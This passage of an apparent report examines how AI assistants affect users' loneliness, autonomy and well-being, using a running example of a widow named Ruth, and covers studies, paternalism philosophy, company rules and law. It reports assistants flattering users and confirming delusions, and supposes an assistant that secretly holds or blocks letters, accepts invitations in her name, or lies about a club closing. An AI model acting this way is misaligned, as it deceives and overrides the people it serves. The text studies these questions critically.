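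A difference of 0.10 is small. If loneliness follows a bell curve, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53 times in 100. The break did not measurably improve people's mood or broader psychological well-being.

The likely explanation is that people turned to others for things they would usually have got from AI, as about 8 per cent of the written answers described. Some asked relatives for recipes, and others talked through ideas with colleagues. Hardly anyone asks for a recipe because they need company, but the conversation helps to meet that need anyway. An assistant could leave Ruth with less company, even if it never acts as her friend. If it finds her a plumber, for example, she has no reason to ring the neighbour for one.

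This trial has limitations. In the two-week group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Participants knew how long they had to give up AI, and they had agreed to do so for $40 a week, which probably excluded people who felt they couldn't manage without it. The effect on loneliness was larger for people with older accounts, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent with AI each day.

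*Living with AI Companions* (2026) suggests a similar route to harm, arguing that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because people see less of one another. It found no significant direct link between chatbot use and well-being. Among people who kept using the chatbots, heavier users later had almost the same well-being as lighter users who had started at the same level (a difference of −0.02, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.09). An assistant that kept Ruth company in the evenings without reducing her contact with people might therefore do her little harm, though the study didn't cover people who stopped using the chatbots.

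### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

People in a trial know that someone is watching them. Developers can also study conversations that people had for their own reasons. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In their terms, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They looked for conversations that could push someone in one of these directions:

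- *Reality distortion potential*: the conversation could lead to false beliefs. Ruth says that the lunch club invites her only out of pity, and the assistant tells her she is certainly right.
- *Value judgment distortion potential*: the person hands over moral judgments. Ruth asks whether it is selfish to stay at home, and accepts the assistant's verdict.
- *Action distortion potential*: the person hands over decisions or actions that express their values. The assistant writes a letter resigning from the club, and Ruth sends it as it stands.

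To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Where the potential was at least moderate, it checked for signs that something had actually gone wrong, such as expressions of regret. A program then grouped similar conversations, and a model summarised each group.

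Anthropic's summary of the research gives the approximate rates:

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe reality distortion potential, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Most of it came from flattery, in which the assistant emphatically confirmed what the user already believed. Less came from invented facts. When some users described elaborate plots against them, the assistant answered "CONFIRMED".

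The overall rates are low partly because so many conversations are about work. About 40 per cent of all conversations involved software development, and under 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8 per cent according to Sharma and colleagues, and about 9.5 per cent in the chart that accompanies Anthropic's summary. Ruth's conversations would mostly be of this kind. The rates are also per conversation, not per person, so 8 per cent could mean that most people have such a conversation occasionally or that a few have one every night.

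The classifier's accuracy is hard to judge. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it on all but the severe cases. Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to small errors. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these false alarms would make up about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent rated severe. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would lower the estimate. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

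### Why potential is not harm

Sharma and colleagues compare the assistant to a doctor. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their illness, so every consultation has a potential for disempowerment. Whether that potential leads to harm depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interest. Similarly, someone may follow an assistant's advice because it is good.

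Ruth's instruction to decline every invitation would probably count as action distortion potential, and her bereavement as vulnerability. But if she wants a year of private mourning and the refusals reflect that, her actions fit her values and she isn't disempowered. To tell, a researcher would need to know what Ruth really values. A transcript doesn't settle that, for the same reasons her other behaviour doesn't.

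The researchers therefore counted signs of actual harm separately. They found signs involving beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and actions in 0.018 per cent, but none involving value judgments. Some people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret something don't always return to tell the chatbot.

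Their definition also leaves out much of what people need. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who values close friendship, understands their situation and keeps trying to make friends is empowered even if they have none. Ruth could therefore be fully empowered and still badly need company. The study measures something closer to autonomy. By that measure, a caretaker system looks suspect from the start, because Sharma and colleagues think an AI risks disempowering people whenever it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, however good its intentions.

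### What users approve of

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received thumbs-ups more often than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase might reflect a change in Claude, its users, what they were willing to confide or who left ratings, but the data can't separate these explanations.

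People who showed signs of having acted against their values gave lower ratings than average. This looks like people revising a first impression in hindsight, but the result is partly built into the method, because regret was one of the signs used to classify them. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs continued to give high ratings.

Since training on users' approval can teach a model to influence them, Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model (they call it a *preference model*) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best of N of them. Suppose that 40 per cent of the replies are disempowering. If the model's scores are unrelated to disempowerment, it will choose a disempowering reply 40 per cent of the time,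 whatever N is. If it always avoids such replies when it can, it will choose one only when all N are disempowering, which for four replies happens 0.4⁴, or about 3 per cent, of the time.

When the preference model chose from more replies, the share of its top choices that were disempowering changed little. So the model didn't favor such answers the way users seemed to, but training an assistant with it wouldn't reduce them either. The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the test is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

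### Handing over personal questions

Sharma and colleagues found that users were rarely passive victims. They usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied this kind of request directly. They distinguish questions that ask an AI to supply a personal judgment from questions that ask for help in reaching one. For Ruth, the difference might look like this:

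| Task | Treating the AI as an oracle | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Does the club secretary pity me? | What might she have meant by this note? |
| Judging right and wrong | Is it selfish to miss the wedding? | How might different people see it? |
| Choosing | Should I go on Thursday? | What are my options for Thursday? |
| Expressing oneself | Write to my sister for me. | Make my letter to her shorter. |

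A language model sorted about 69,000 prompts from two public collections into these categories. People asked for a verdict in more than 90 per cent of the prompts about understanding someone or judging right and wrong, but in about 45 per cent of those about choosing what to do.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed about 141,000 messages that 52 people donated from their own accounts, dating back to December 2022. Among personal questions, the odds that a given person asked for a verdict rose by about 40 per cent a year. These requests didn't clearly increase as a share of everything people typed, partly because people asked the AI less often to write personal messages for them.

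Before seeing the analysis, the donors said which kinds of request they made most often, and only 12 of the 52 named the right one. They tended to overstate how often they asked for help and understate how often they asked for answers. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. One donor wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Nineteen said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts, but nobody checked whether they did.

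The wording of a question doesn't show that someone has surrendered their judgment. People ask friends "Am I being unreasonable?" without doing so, and hardly anyone would ask a friend for a survey of perspectives. Cheng and colleagues point out that oracles can be useful because of how people react to them. If Ruth asks whether to go on Thursday, hears "no" and feels disappointed, she has learned something about what she wants. The data show what people asked, but usually not whether they followed the answer.

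In one experiment, 520 people each discussed a decision they were unsure about with a language model, though some believed their partner was another participant. People who knew they were talking to an AI asked for a verdict in 20 per cent of their messages, compared with 11 per cent among those who thought they were talking to a person. So people also ask each other for verdicts, but less often. The models behaved differently when posing as people, which may explain part of the gap.

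How an assistant behaves may also encourage such questions. Cheng and colleagues examined conversations from the three-week trial of flattering, challenging and neutral AI. About 5.5 per cent of messages to both the flattering and the challenging versions asked for a verdict, compared with 4.4 per cent for the neutral version. Ruth may therefore be as inclined to hand her decisions to an assistant that argues with her as to one that agrees with everything she says.

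### Well-being among Claude's users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examines whether people who use AI are doing well, which none of the evidence above shows. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, the company surveyed 2,192 users in March, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to their usage records. People rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Just under 70 per cent said life was going well or very well, about the same as in the general public.

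These ratings were barely related to how much people used Claude. They were more closely related to *intentionality*, Anthropic's measure of whether people use AI on purpose and feel in control of their use. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* ("Are you better off since AI came along?"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that people with higher intentionality scored better on all four measures. The strongest correlation, with self-knowledge, was 0.36, so intentionality accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in self-knowledge.

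This could mean that using AI deliberately is good for people, or that people whose lives are in order do most things deliberately. The two questionnaires also overlap, since someone who says they understand their own decisions will probably say the same about their decisions to use AI. Intentionality is also self-reported, and most of the donors in the oracle study were wrong about which kind of request they made most, so people who feel in control of an assistant may not be.

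Only capability changed significantly between March and September, falling from an average of 4.21 to 4.12. Huxiu reports a fall of 0.27 among users aged 18 to 24. 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), says that figure comes from a single question about building new skills and knowledge. In interviews about skills, 25 per cent of this age group said AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7 per cent of people aged 45 and over. But Ifeng also reports that people who increased their use of Claude came to feel slightly more capable. Without a group of similar people who didn't use AI, nobody can tell whether the assistant caused the fall. Young adults may have felt less capable that year for other reasons, such as trouble finding work.

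The study draws on self-determination theory, and its four measures cover some of what theories of need include:

| Measure | Nearest need | What it could miss about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | No single need; it is an overall verdict | That she has stopped hoping for more |
| Capability | Competence | Whether she could still join the lunch club if she wished |
| Self-knowledge | The ability to deliberate, part of autonomy for Doyal and Gough | That grief has distorted her forecasts |
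| Relationships | Relatedness, or close personal relationships | That her friends have stopped writing |

"Capability" here means confidence in one's own skills, which has little to do with the real options that Nussbaum and Sen call capabilities. Autonomy has no measure of its own, though intentionality covers the part of it that concerns AI. The four measures omit health and material security, which appear on nearly every list of needs, and the personal commitments that Fardell counts as needs. Ruth could give high ratings on all four in a year when she broke her promise to mourn or stopped seeing a doctor.

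### Developers studying their own users

Anthropic employed two of the four researchers who wrote *Who's in Charge?*, including the first author, and ran the well-being study itself. A company in this position chooses the questions, holds the data and decides what to publish. Anthropic also used Claude to judge conversations with Claude. The results aren't especially flattering to Anthropic, which is some reassurance, and Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts so others can apply them to other assistants. Still, the people in these samples had chosen Claude. According to Ifeng, the well-being study recruited active, paying users, so it would have missed anyone who stopped using Claude because it was bad for them.

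Outside researchers have only limited ways to study how people use assistants. Anthropic acknowledges in *enabling independent research* that a few laboratories hold most of the data on real use and often analyze it to answer their own questions. In the spring of 2026, the company let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude conversations, though its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final designs. Stanford and Oxford each received an analysis of about 250,000 conversations. Researchers can bypass the company by using donated data, as in the oracle study, but only 52 of the 139 people who qualified for that study completed it.

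### When the measures disagree

The studies seem to conflict on whether the amount of AI use matters. Heavier users were lonelier in the trial by Fang and colleagues, but Anthropic found almost no link between use and well-being. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI made people less lonely, regardless of how much they had used it each day.

These results can all be true, because a correlation can hide an effect. Suppose each daily hour with an assistant adds half a point to a person's loneliness score. Sociable people would score 2 without it, but they use it for two hours a day at work, so they score 3. Solitary people would score 2.5 without it, but they use it for one hour, so they also score 3. A survey would show no relation between use and loneliness, although everybody would be less lonely without the assistant. With other numbers, the same effect could look larger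 than it is, or look like a benefit. This is a reason to trust the randomised comparison more on this point, despite its uneven dropout.

The same reasoning applies to competence. People felt more competent two weeks after their break from AI, yet Claude users who increased their use felt slightly more capable. Someone who takes on harder work may use Claude more and gain confidence from the work. The trial is better evidence about what a break does, but it lasted only a few weeks. Neither study tested anyone's skills, so what people felt may not match what they could do.

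Disagreements between approval and regret are harder to resolve. Suppose Ruth's assistant writes her letter of resignation from the lunch club. Ruth gives the letter a thumbs-up that evening and regrets it in June. By then she knows what happened, but her later judgment can still be misleading. She may regret an honest letter only because the secretary took offence, even though it expressed her values. And if the assistant had convinced her that the club never wanted her, she might still approve of the letter in June because she would still believe it.

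## Arguments and written rules on overruling people for their own good

If Ruth's assistant had foreseen that she would regret resigning from the lunch club, it could have warned her, held the letter back for a few days, or refused to send it. All three would have been for her own good, but they would have interfered with her to very different degrees.

*Paternalism* means interfering with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* treats these as three separate conditions, all of which must hold. If Ruth had asked her assistant to keep important letters for a week before sending them, the delay would not be paternalistic, because she agreed to it. Refusing to send a letter that slanders the club secretary isn't paternalistic either, because the refusal protects somebody else. Philosophers disagree about what counts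 as interference, for example whether a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a suicidal husband limits his freedom.

### Degrees of interference

*Soft* paternalism, the mildest kind, corrects ignorance or impairment. In an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and nobody can warn him in time. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, they must let him.

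Other paternalists steer people while leaving the choice open. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler recommend *nudges*, which change how options appear without forbidding any of them or making them much more expensive. A canteen might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol new staff in a pension unless they opt out. A *hard* paternalist would sometimes override a choice even if the person is well informed and thinking clearly.

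A reminder, a delay or a refusal by Ruth's assistant could be mild or serious, depending on how the assistant goes about it:

| Action | Mild version | Serious version |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | It mentions once that the wedding is in June | It raises the wedding every evening until she gives in |
| Delay | It tells her the letter will go tomorrow unless she wants it sent now | It holds the letter and lets her think it has gone |
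| Refusal | It declines to write the letter but will send one she writes herself | It blocks her own letter, or accepts the lunch in her name |

Few people would call a single reminder paternalistic, since it takes nothing away from Ruth, although Sunstein counts reminders as nudges. The open delay is like stopping the man at the bridge, as long as the letter goes out once she confirms it. The refusal is harder to classify. A friend who won't post a letter for you hardly limits your freedom, because you can walk to the postbox yourself. But if the assistant handles all of Ruth's correspondence and she no longer knows how to manage without it, its refusal comes close to overriding her.

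The assistant has little excuse for hiding its nudges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option influenced people just as much when researchers told them about it. If that holds for other nudges, the assistant can disclose them and still be effective.

Almost everyone accepts interference in the bridge case, but not all of Ruth's refusals can be treated the same way. Soft paternalism allows interference when someone is not choosing voluntarily, and grief might count as an impairment. However, the man at the bridge can settle the matter with one answer, while Ruth could confirm her wishes every week for a year and the assistant could still attribute each confirmation to grief. A soft paternalist with a broad definition of impairment will override people as often as a hard paternalist.

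In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe instead asks whether the person is wrong by her own standards, including those of her "true" or "ideal" self, or only by someone else's. Correcting Ruth by her own standards sounds much more respectful. If she wants peace, and unexplained refusals will bring worried relatives to her door, the assistant can point out that her method defeats her aim. But the assistant can't observe her ideal self, so it would have to construct it from normative assumptions and could easily build someone else's standards into it.

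### Mill's two arguments

Mill held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. He wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Dworkin explains in *Paternalism* that Mill relied on two kinds of argument for this view, one about the results of interference and one about the value of free choice.

The argument about results rests on self-knowledge. Even an ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than others can, and has a stronger interest in how their life goes. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false, or may be true of most people but not of the person in question. So when society interferes in someone's private life, it will probably do so wrongly. An official who ordered Ruth to attend a lunch club because widows need company would make this kind of mistake.

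The other argument would apply even if the official were right about Ruth. In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt's idea that the purpose of human life is to develop one's powers as fully and harmoniously as possible. Making choices exercises perception, judgment and self-control, which weaken without use, as muscles do. Mill also suggests that a way of living can be best for someone simply because it is "his own mode". On this view, a year of mourning that Ruth chose could be better than a more cheerful year someone else arranged.

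### If the machine predicts better

Now suppose the assistant predicts Ruth's well-being more accurately than she does. It has her messages and sleep record, and has learned from many other mourners. Nobody has shown that an assistant can do this for someone in Ruth's position, but Mill's argument should not depend on machines continuing to predict badly.

Most of the argument from self-knowledge would then fail, because the assistant would no longer be applying a general rule about widows to someone it doesn't know. Mill's point about interest would remain. Ruth cares how her year goes, while the company behind the assistant also cares whether she renews her subscription. Better predictions make that difference more important, because someone who can foresee how Ruth will react can use the knowledge for her benefit or their own.

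If the machine forecasts Ruth's mood, health and friendships, its superior accuracy covers only those. Deciding for herself may also be part of what makes her life go well. If so, arranging a successful lunch without asking her does her some harm that the forecast omits. A designer could include that harm, but would have to choose how much weight to give it, as in the calculation of when a machine should overrule someone. The assistant would still interfere if the benefit were large enough. Dworkin makes the general point that a utilitarian argument, which judges actions by their results, can create only a presumption against paternalism, not an absolute ban.

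The comparison with muscles has a similar limit. An assistant that knew how much practice Ruth needed could let her choose her meals and walks while it made the important decisions, much as parents let small children choose their socks. She might keep her abilities, but her freedom would depend on the assistant's opinion of what was good for her.

Only an argument from rights is unaffected by how well the machine predicts. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes the view that people have a right of autonomy, which paternalism violates even when it turns out well. Anyone who holds this view without exceptions must let Ruth refuse a hospital appointment that would save her life. Many people find that too strict, and Mill himself made an exception for people who want to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. By the same reasoning, if Ruth asks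 her assistant to make all her decisions, she should be able to go back to making them herself at any time.

Better predictions are a stronger reason to inform Ruth than to overrule her. The assistant could tell her that she enjoyed seeing someone on nine of the last ten occasions when it expected her to. If that changes her mind, there is no need to overrule her. If it doesn't, she may doubt the forecast, or she may accept it but care more about her promise to mourn. Predicting accurately what she will enjoy doesn't give the assistant the authority to decide how much that promise should matter to her.

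### When obedience is neglect

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that an assistant can fail people by giving them what they want. It describes someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who rarely replies. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. After several weeks of the same answer, the assistant may have helped the person put off facing the situation, even though a rater who judged each reply separately would find nothing wrong.

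Discomfort can also be part of a good life. Anderson and colleagues give as examples a woman in labour and an athlete who trains hard for a personal record. An assistant that spared Ruth every painful afternoon would keep her from the wedding, which she might later count among the best days of the year.

They compare the assistant they want with people we trust: a parent who refuses a child's constant requests for sweets, a therapist who doesn't accept every story a client tells, and a mentor who doesn't praise every idea. But only the parent overrides anyone, and that person is a child. The therapist and the mentor say unwelcome things to adults, who may disagree and leave. So the comparison is a good argument for an assistant that speaks up, but a much weaker one for an assistant that acts against Ruth's instructions.

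Neglect also requires responsibility. A carer who throws away someone's clinic letters without telling them is neglecting them, while a shopkeeper who sells an adult too many sweets is not. Ruth's assistant is closer to the carer, because it may be the only one who has read all her messages. Her instruction to decline everything doesn't excuse it if it files three reminders about a check-up under "declined" without telling her.

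There is some case for going further in an emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument from hypothetical agreement, which holds that we would all accept a brief intervention to prevent a suicide because we know that anyone can become depressed. The intervention would let others find out whether we were ill and try to treat us. Before her husband's illness, Ruth might also have agreed that someone should call her sister if she stopped eating. It is much less likely that everyone would agree to let a machine manage their social life through a year of ordinary grief.

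### How a machine differs from a parent, doctor or guardian

We already let some people overrule others for their own good, within limits. Several of those limits depend on facts about human caretakers that are not true of Ruth's assistant.

A human caretaker's mistakes usually affect few people. Suppose 10,000 grief counsellors each follow their own theory, and each theory has an independent one in five chance of being wrong. About 2,000 counsellors would be wrong, their clients would do worse than other people's, and somebody might notice. If one assistant applied a single theory with the same chance of error to all the mourners, there would be a one in five chance that it was wrong for all of them at once. The expected harm is the same, but a wrong theory would leave few people for comparison. On the other hand, a developer that studies the results can correct every copy of an assistant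 in a day, while a counsellor may repeat the same mistake for forty years.

The assistant also has information that a doctor would have to ask for. It has read Ruth's letters to her husband and can tell at what time of night she is most easily persuaded. This could improve its advice, but it also gives it more power over her decisions. After seeing a doctor, Ruth can walk home, think about the advice and ask her sister. She never gets away from the assistant like this, and if her sister's replies come through it, the assistant partly controls that second opinion too.

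Doctors have commercial interests too, and some have recommended operations because they were profitable, but patients can at least understand that temptation. Anderson and colleagues point out that charging by usage and measuring retention both reward longer conversations, even if a person would be better off having fewer of them. If Ruth's assistant advises against the lunch club, she can't tell whether her interests or its owner's led to that advice, and the assistant may not be able to tell her.

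The largest difference is that Ruth has nowhere to appeal. A court normally appoints a guardian for an adult only after hearing evidence that the person cannot manage their own affairs, and it can supervise the guardian and end the arrangement. Colleagues and a licensing body can review a doctor's decisions. Ruth's assistant can decide in a fraction of a second that her refusal doesn't reflect her real wishes, without giving evidence to anyone. If it acts without telling her, she won't know there is a decision to challenge. This seems a good reason to allow machines less paternalism than we allow people, even if the machines judge better on average.

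### Goals that users set themselves

Three proposals from 2026 aim to make assistants care about people's well-being without taking over their lives. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that avoiding harm is too low an aim for AI, because an assistant can pass every safety test and still do nothing to help people flourish. They want systems to actively support flourishing, with each person or community deciding what flourishing means.

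They distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to help bring their immediate actions into line with their higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Ruth could tell her assistant that she wants to keep her friends through this year, and ask it to object if she starts losing them. If it later questioned one of her refusals, it would be acting on her instructions.

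Laukkonen and colleagues think any central attempt to define the good life will turn into paternalism or authoritarianism, so they propose a market in which independent organisations sell sets of values that people add to a general model. An educational charity, for example, could sell a homeschooling package. Communities could write their own packages and split off when they disagreed. Ruth might choose a package from her church or from an association for bereaved people.

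This would reduce the danger of applying one theory of grief to everybody. It would also let people compare how mourners fare with different packages. But a newly bereaved person is in a poor position to choose a theory of grief, and many people would probably keep whatever package came with the assistant. Children would have to live with the homeschooling package their parents chose. And if a package taught Ruth to distrust outsiders, she could find it hard to leave after believing it for a year.

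The proposal also leaves some choices to developers. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that developers could anchor their models to values that recur in many cultures, such as safety, relationships and agency, though they concede that not everyone accepts even these. They leave open when an assistant may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who is accountable if it is wrong. Asking users to state their goals helps, but if a goal conflicts with a later request, the assistant still has to decide which to follow.

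### Training for how things turn out

Anderson and colleagues make a narrower proposal. They want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. Ordinary training could remain the default for tasks such as coding and summarising.

A person would pick one of three roles for the assistant. A *concierge* does what they ask, a *collaborator* thinks the matter through with them, and a *coach* challenges them. If Ruth picked the coach, it might ask why she was resigning from the club. It would have to briefly link the question to a goal she had stated or to evidence, and she could still overrule it or switch back to the concierge.

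To train such a mode, developers need some measure of how things turned out. The cheapest option is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. A more expensive one is to compare whole conversations by what people report days or weeks later, including how much they regret. In between, a model could learn to predict the final outcome from part of a conversation and provide earlier feedback. One known way of doing this adds

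γh(s′) − h(s)

to the reward at each step. This is the kind of term that a person's behaviour can't reveal, with h(s) as the predicted outcome in situation s. If γ is 1 and a reply raises the prediction for Ruth from 5 to 6, the system earns one extra point at once. These additions speed up learning without changing which policy is best, but Anderson and colleagues stress that someone must still specify the outcome.

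Anderson and colleagues reply to several objections. Some people will find a challenging assistant annoying, but nobody has to use it. Following up with people for weeks threatens their privacy, so the follow-up should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. Changing only the product's menus and settings would be easier than changing its training, but the settings would have to work against a model that had learned to seek approval. They answer the objection about paternalism by pointing to the user's freedom to choose, understand and overrule, but admit that defaults and labels can still steer people.

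When the mode is voluntary, the people who would gain most from a coach may be the least likely to pick one. If Ruth is sure that nobody wants her company, she will choose the concierge. Making the coach the default would reach her, but it would also put a lot of questions to people who only wanted their letters sent. An assistant judged by outcome ratings can lower Ruth's regret by helping her choose well, but also by persuading her afterwards that she chose well.

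### Duties of loyalty

Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers owe their clients a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to act in the client's best interests and not exploit their trust. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that assistants which present themselves as advisers should meet the same standard. Assistants currently owe users no such duty, so one could favour an advertiser without telling the user.

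Erickson's standard would mainly require an assistant to consider the user's best interests in good faith, disclose or avoid conflicts of interest, and protect what the user tells it. If a payday lender had funded the platform, the assistant would have to say so when somebody asked about business loans. If Ruth's assistant belonged to a company that also sold a companionship service, it would have to tell her that before advising her against the lunch club. It also couldn't sell the information that she had recently been widowed.

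A common objection is that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty. Erickson answers that assistants, unlike hammers, act as confidants, and that the law could in any case place the duty on the companies that design and run them. Erickson also rejects the complaint that this is impractical, because law firms and medical practices could have made the same excuse.

This is the most convincing proposal for dealing with commercial owners, because a court can investigate who paid whom without a theory of grief. It does much less about paternalism. A completely loyal adviser can still be overbearing, and the professions Erickson draws on differ about who decides. A lawyer generally pursues the aims a client has chosen, while a guardian may choose for the person in their care. Both are fiduciaries, so calling the assistant a fiduciary doesn't establish which it should resemble. Erickson wants it to be an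 adviser, not a moral authority, and would let it give someone information about vaping along with a warning. For Erickson, whether it should refuse depends on how severe, likely and immediate the harm is and whether it affects other people, with the details left to careful judgment in each case.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell et al.) asks Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, even if those decisions may harm them. For example, Claude may express concern about a legal but very dangerous activity, but should accept that the choice is the person's own.

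Under Anthropic's guidelines, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. But if someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

Several passages would help in Ruth's case. Askell and colleagues object to giving people a watered-down version of what they asked for without telling them, which rules out silently altering letters, as in Yang's experiment. Claude should make clear when it won't do something, though it need not always explain why. They hold actions that nobody requested to a higher standard than requested ones, so accepting a lunch on Ruth's behalf would need more justification than declining it. They also forbid Claude to create false impressions, including by selective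 emphasis, so it could choose gentle words about the lunch club but not pretend that the club might close.

Beyond this, the constitution leaves much to Claude's judgment. Its few absolute prohibitions cover things like weapons of mass destruction and seizures of power. Claude must weigh both autonomy and well-being, and the constitution doesn't rank them. To avoid imposing its own idea of the good, Claude can draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom, according to which it is wrong to foster isolation, to be paternalistic or to moralise. These standards conflict in Ruth's case, because doing what she asks may isolate her and resisting may be disrespectful.

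Askell and colleagues chose judgment over detailed rules. They worry that if they trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, it might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. This concern is reasonable, but without such rules Ruth can't know in advance what her assistant will do, and an outsider would find it hard to show that it had done wrong.

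OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a formal framework for how its models should behave. In a February 2025 post, OpenAI explains that models follow a chain of command, with instructions from the company first, then from the developer who built the product, then from the user. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines. The models should help people make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that replies should aim to benefit the user, not to increase revenue or time on the site that does the user no good.

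OpenAI has gone further on dependence. Search Engine Journal reports that since October 2025 the company has trained ChatGPT to recognise when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with real people and professional help. OpenAI is targeting unhealthy attachment that could replace support from others or interfere with daily life. In its own evaluations, an updated model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of this standard.

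The model still has to judge when an attachment is unhealthy and when time spent talking to it does someone good. It must also reconcile two instructions that could conflict. If Ruth has decided on a private year and talks to ChatGPT every evening, she may see encouragement to ring her friends as steering with an agenda.

Both companies wrote these rules for themselves and can change them, but publishing them at least lets outsiders compare what an assistant does with what its developer intended.

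### What the law requires

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines them partly by need, as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes systems that people use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. An assistant that handles Ruth's diary and also keeps her company could well fall under the law, even if nobody sold it as a companion.

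The operator must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. At least every three hours of continued use, it must remind users it knows to be children to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. These duties leave an operator comparatively little room for interpretation, but they hardly address Ruth's problem. She is an adult, knows that she is talking to a machine and isn't suicidal. The law doesn't require the assistant to notice that she has lost her friends, or restrict how firmly it may push her to see them.

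Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way. It doesn't list grief, though a lawyer might argue that a recent widow who lives alone is in a particular social situation.

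The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so good intentions are no defence. But it also requires significant harm, so it can miss paternalistic deception. Suppose the assistant gets Ruth back to the lunch club by lying that it is about to close, and she enjoys herself. The assistant has deceived her into a choice she would not otherwise have made, but it has probably done her no significant harm, so Article 5 may not apply. A court would have to decide whether breaking her promise to mourn in private counts as harm.
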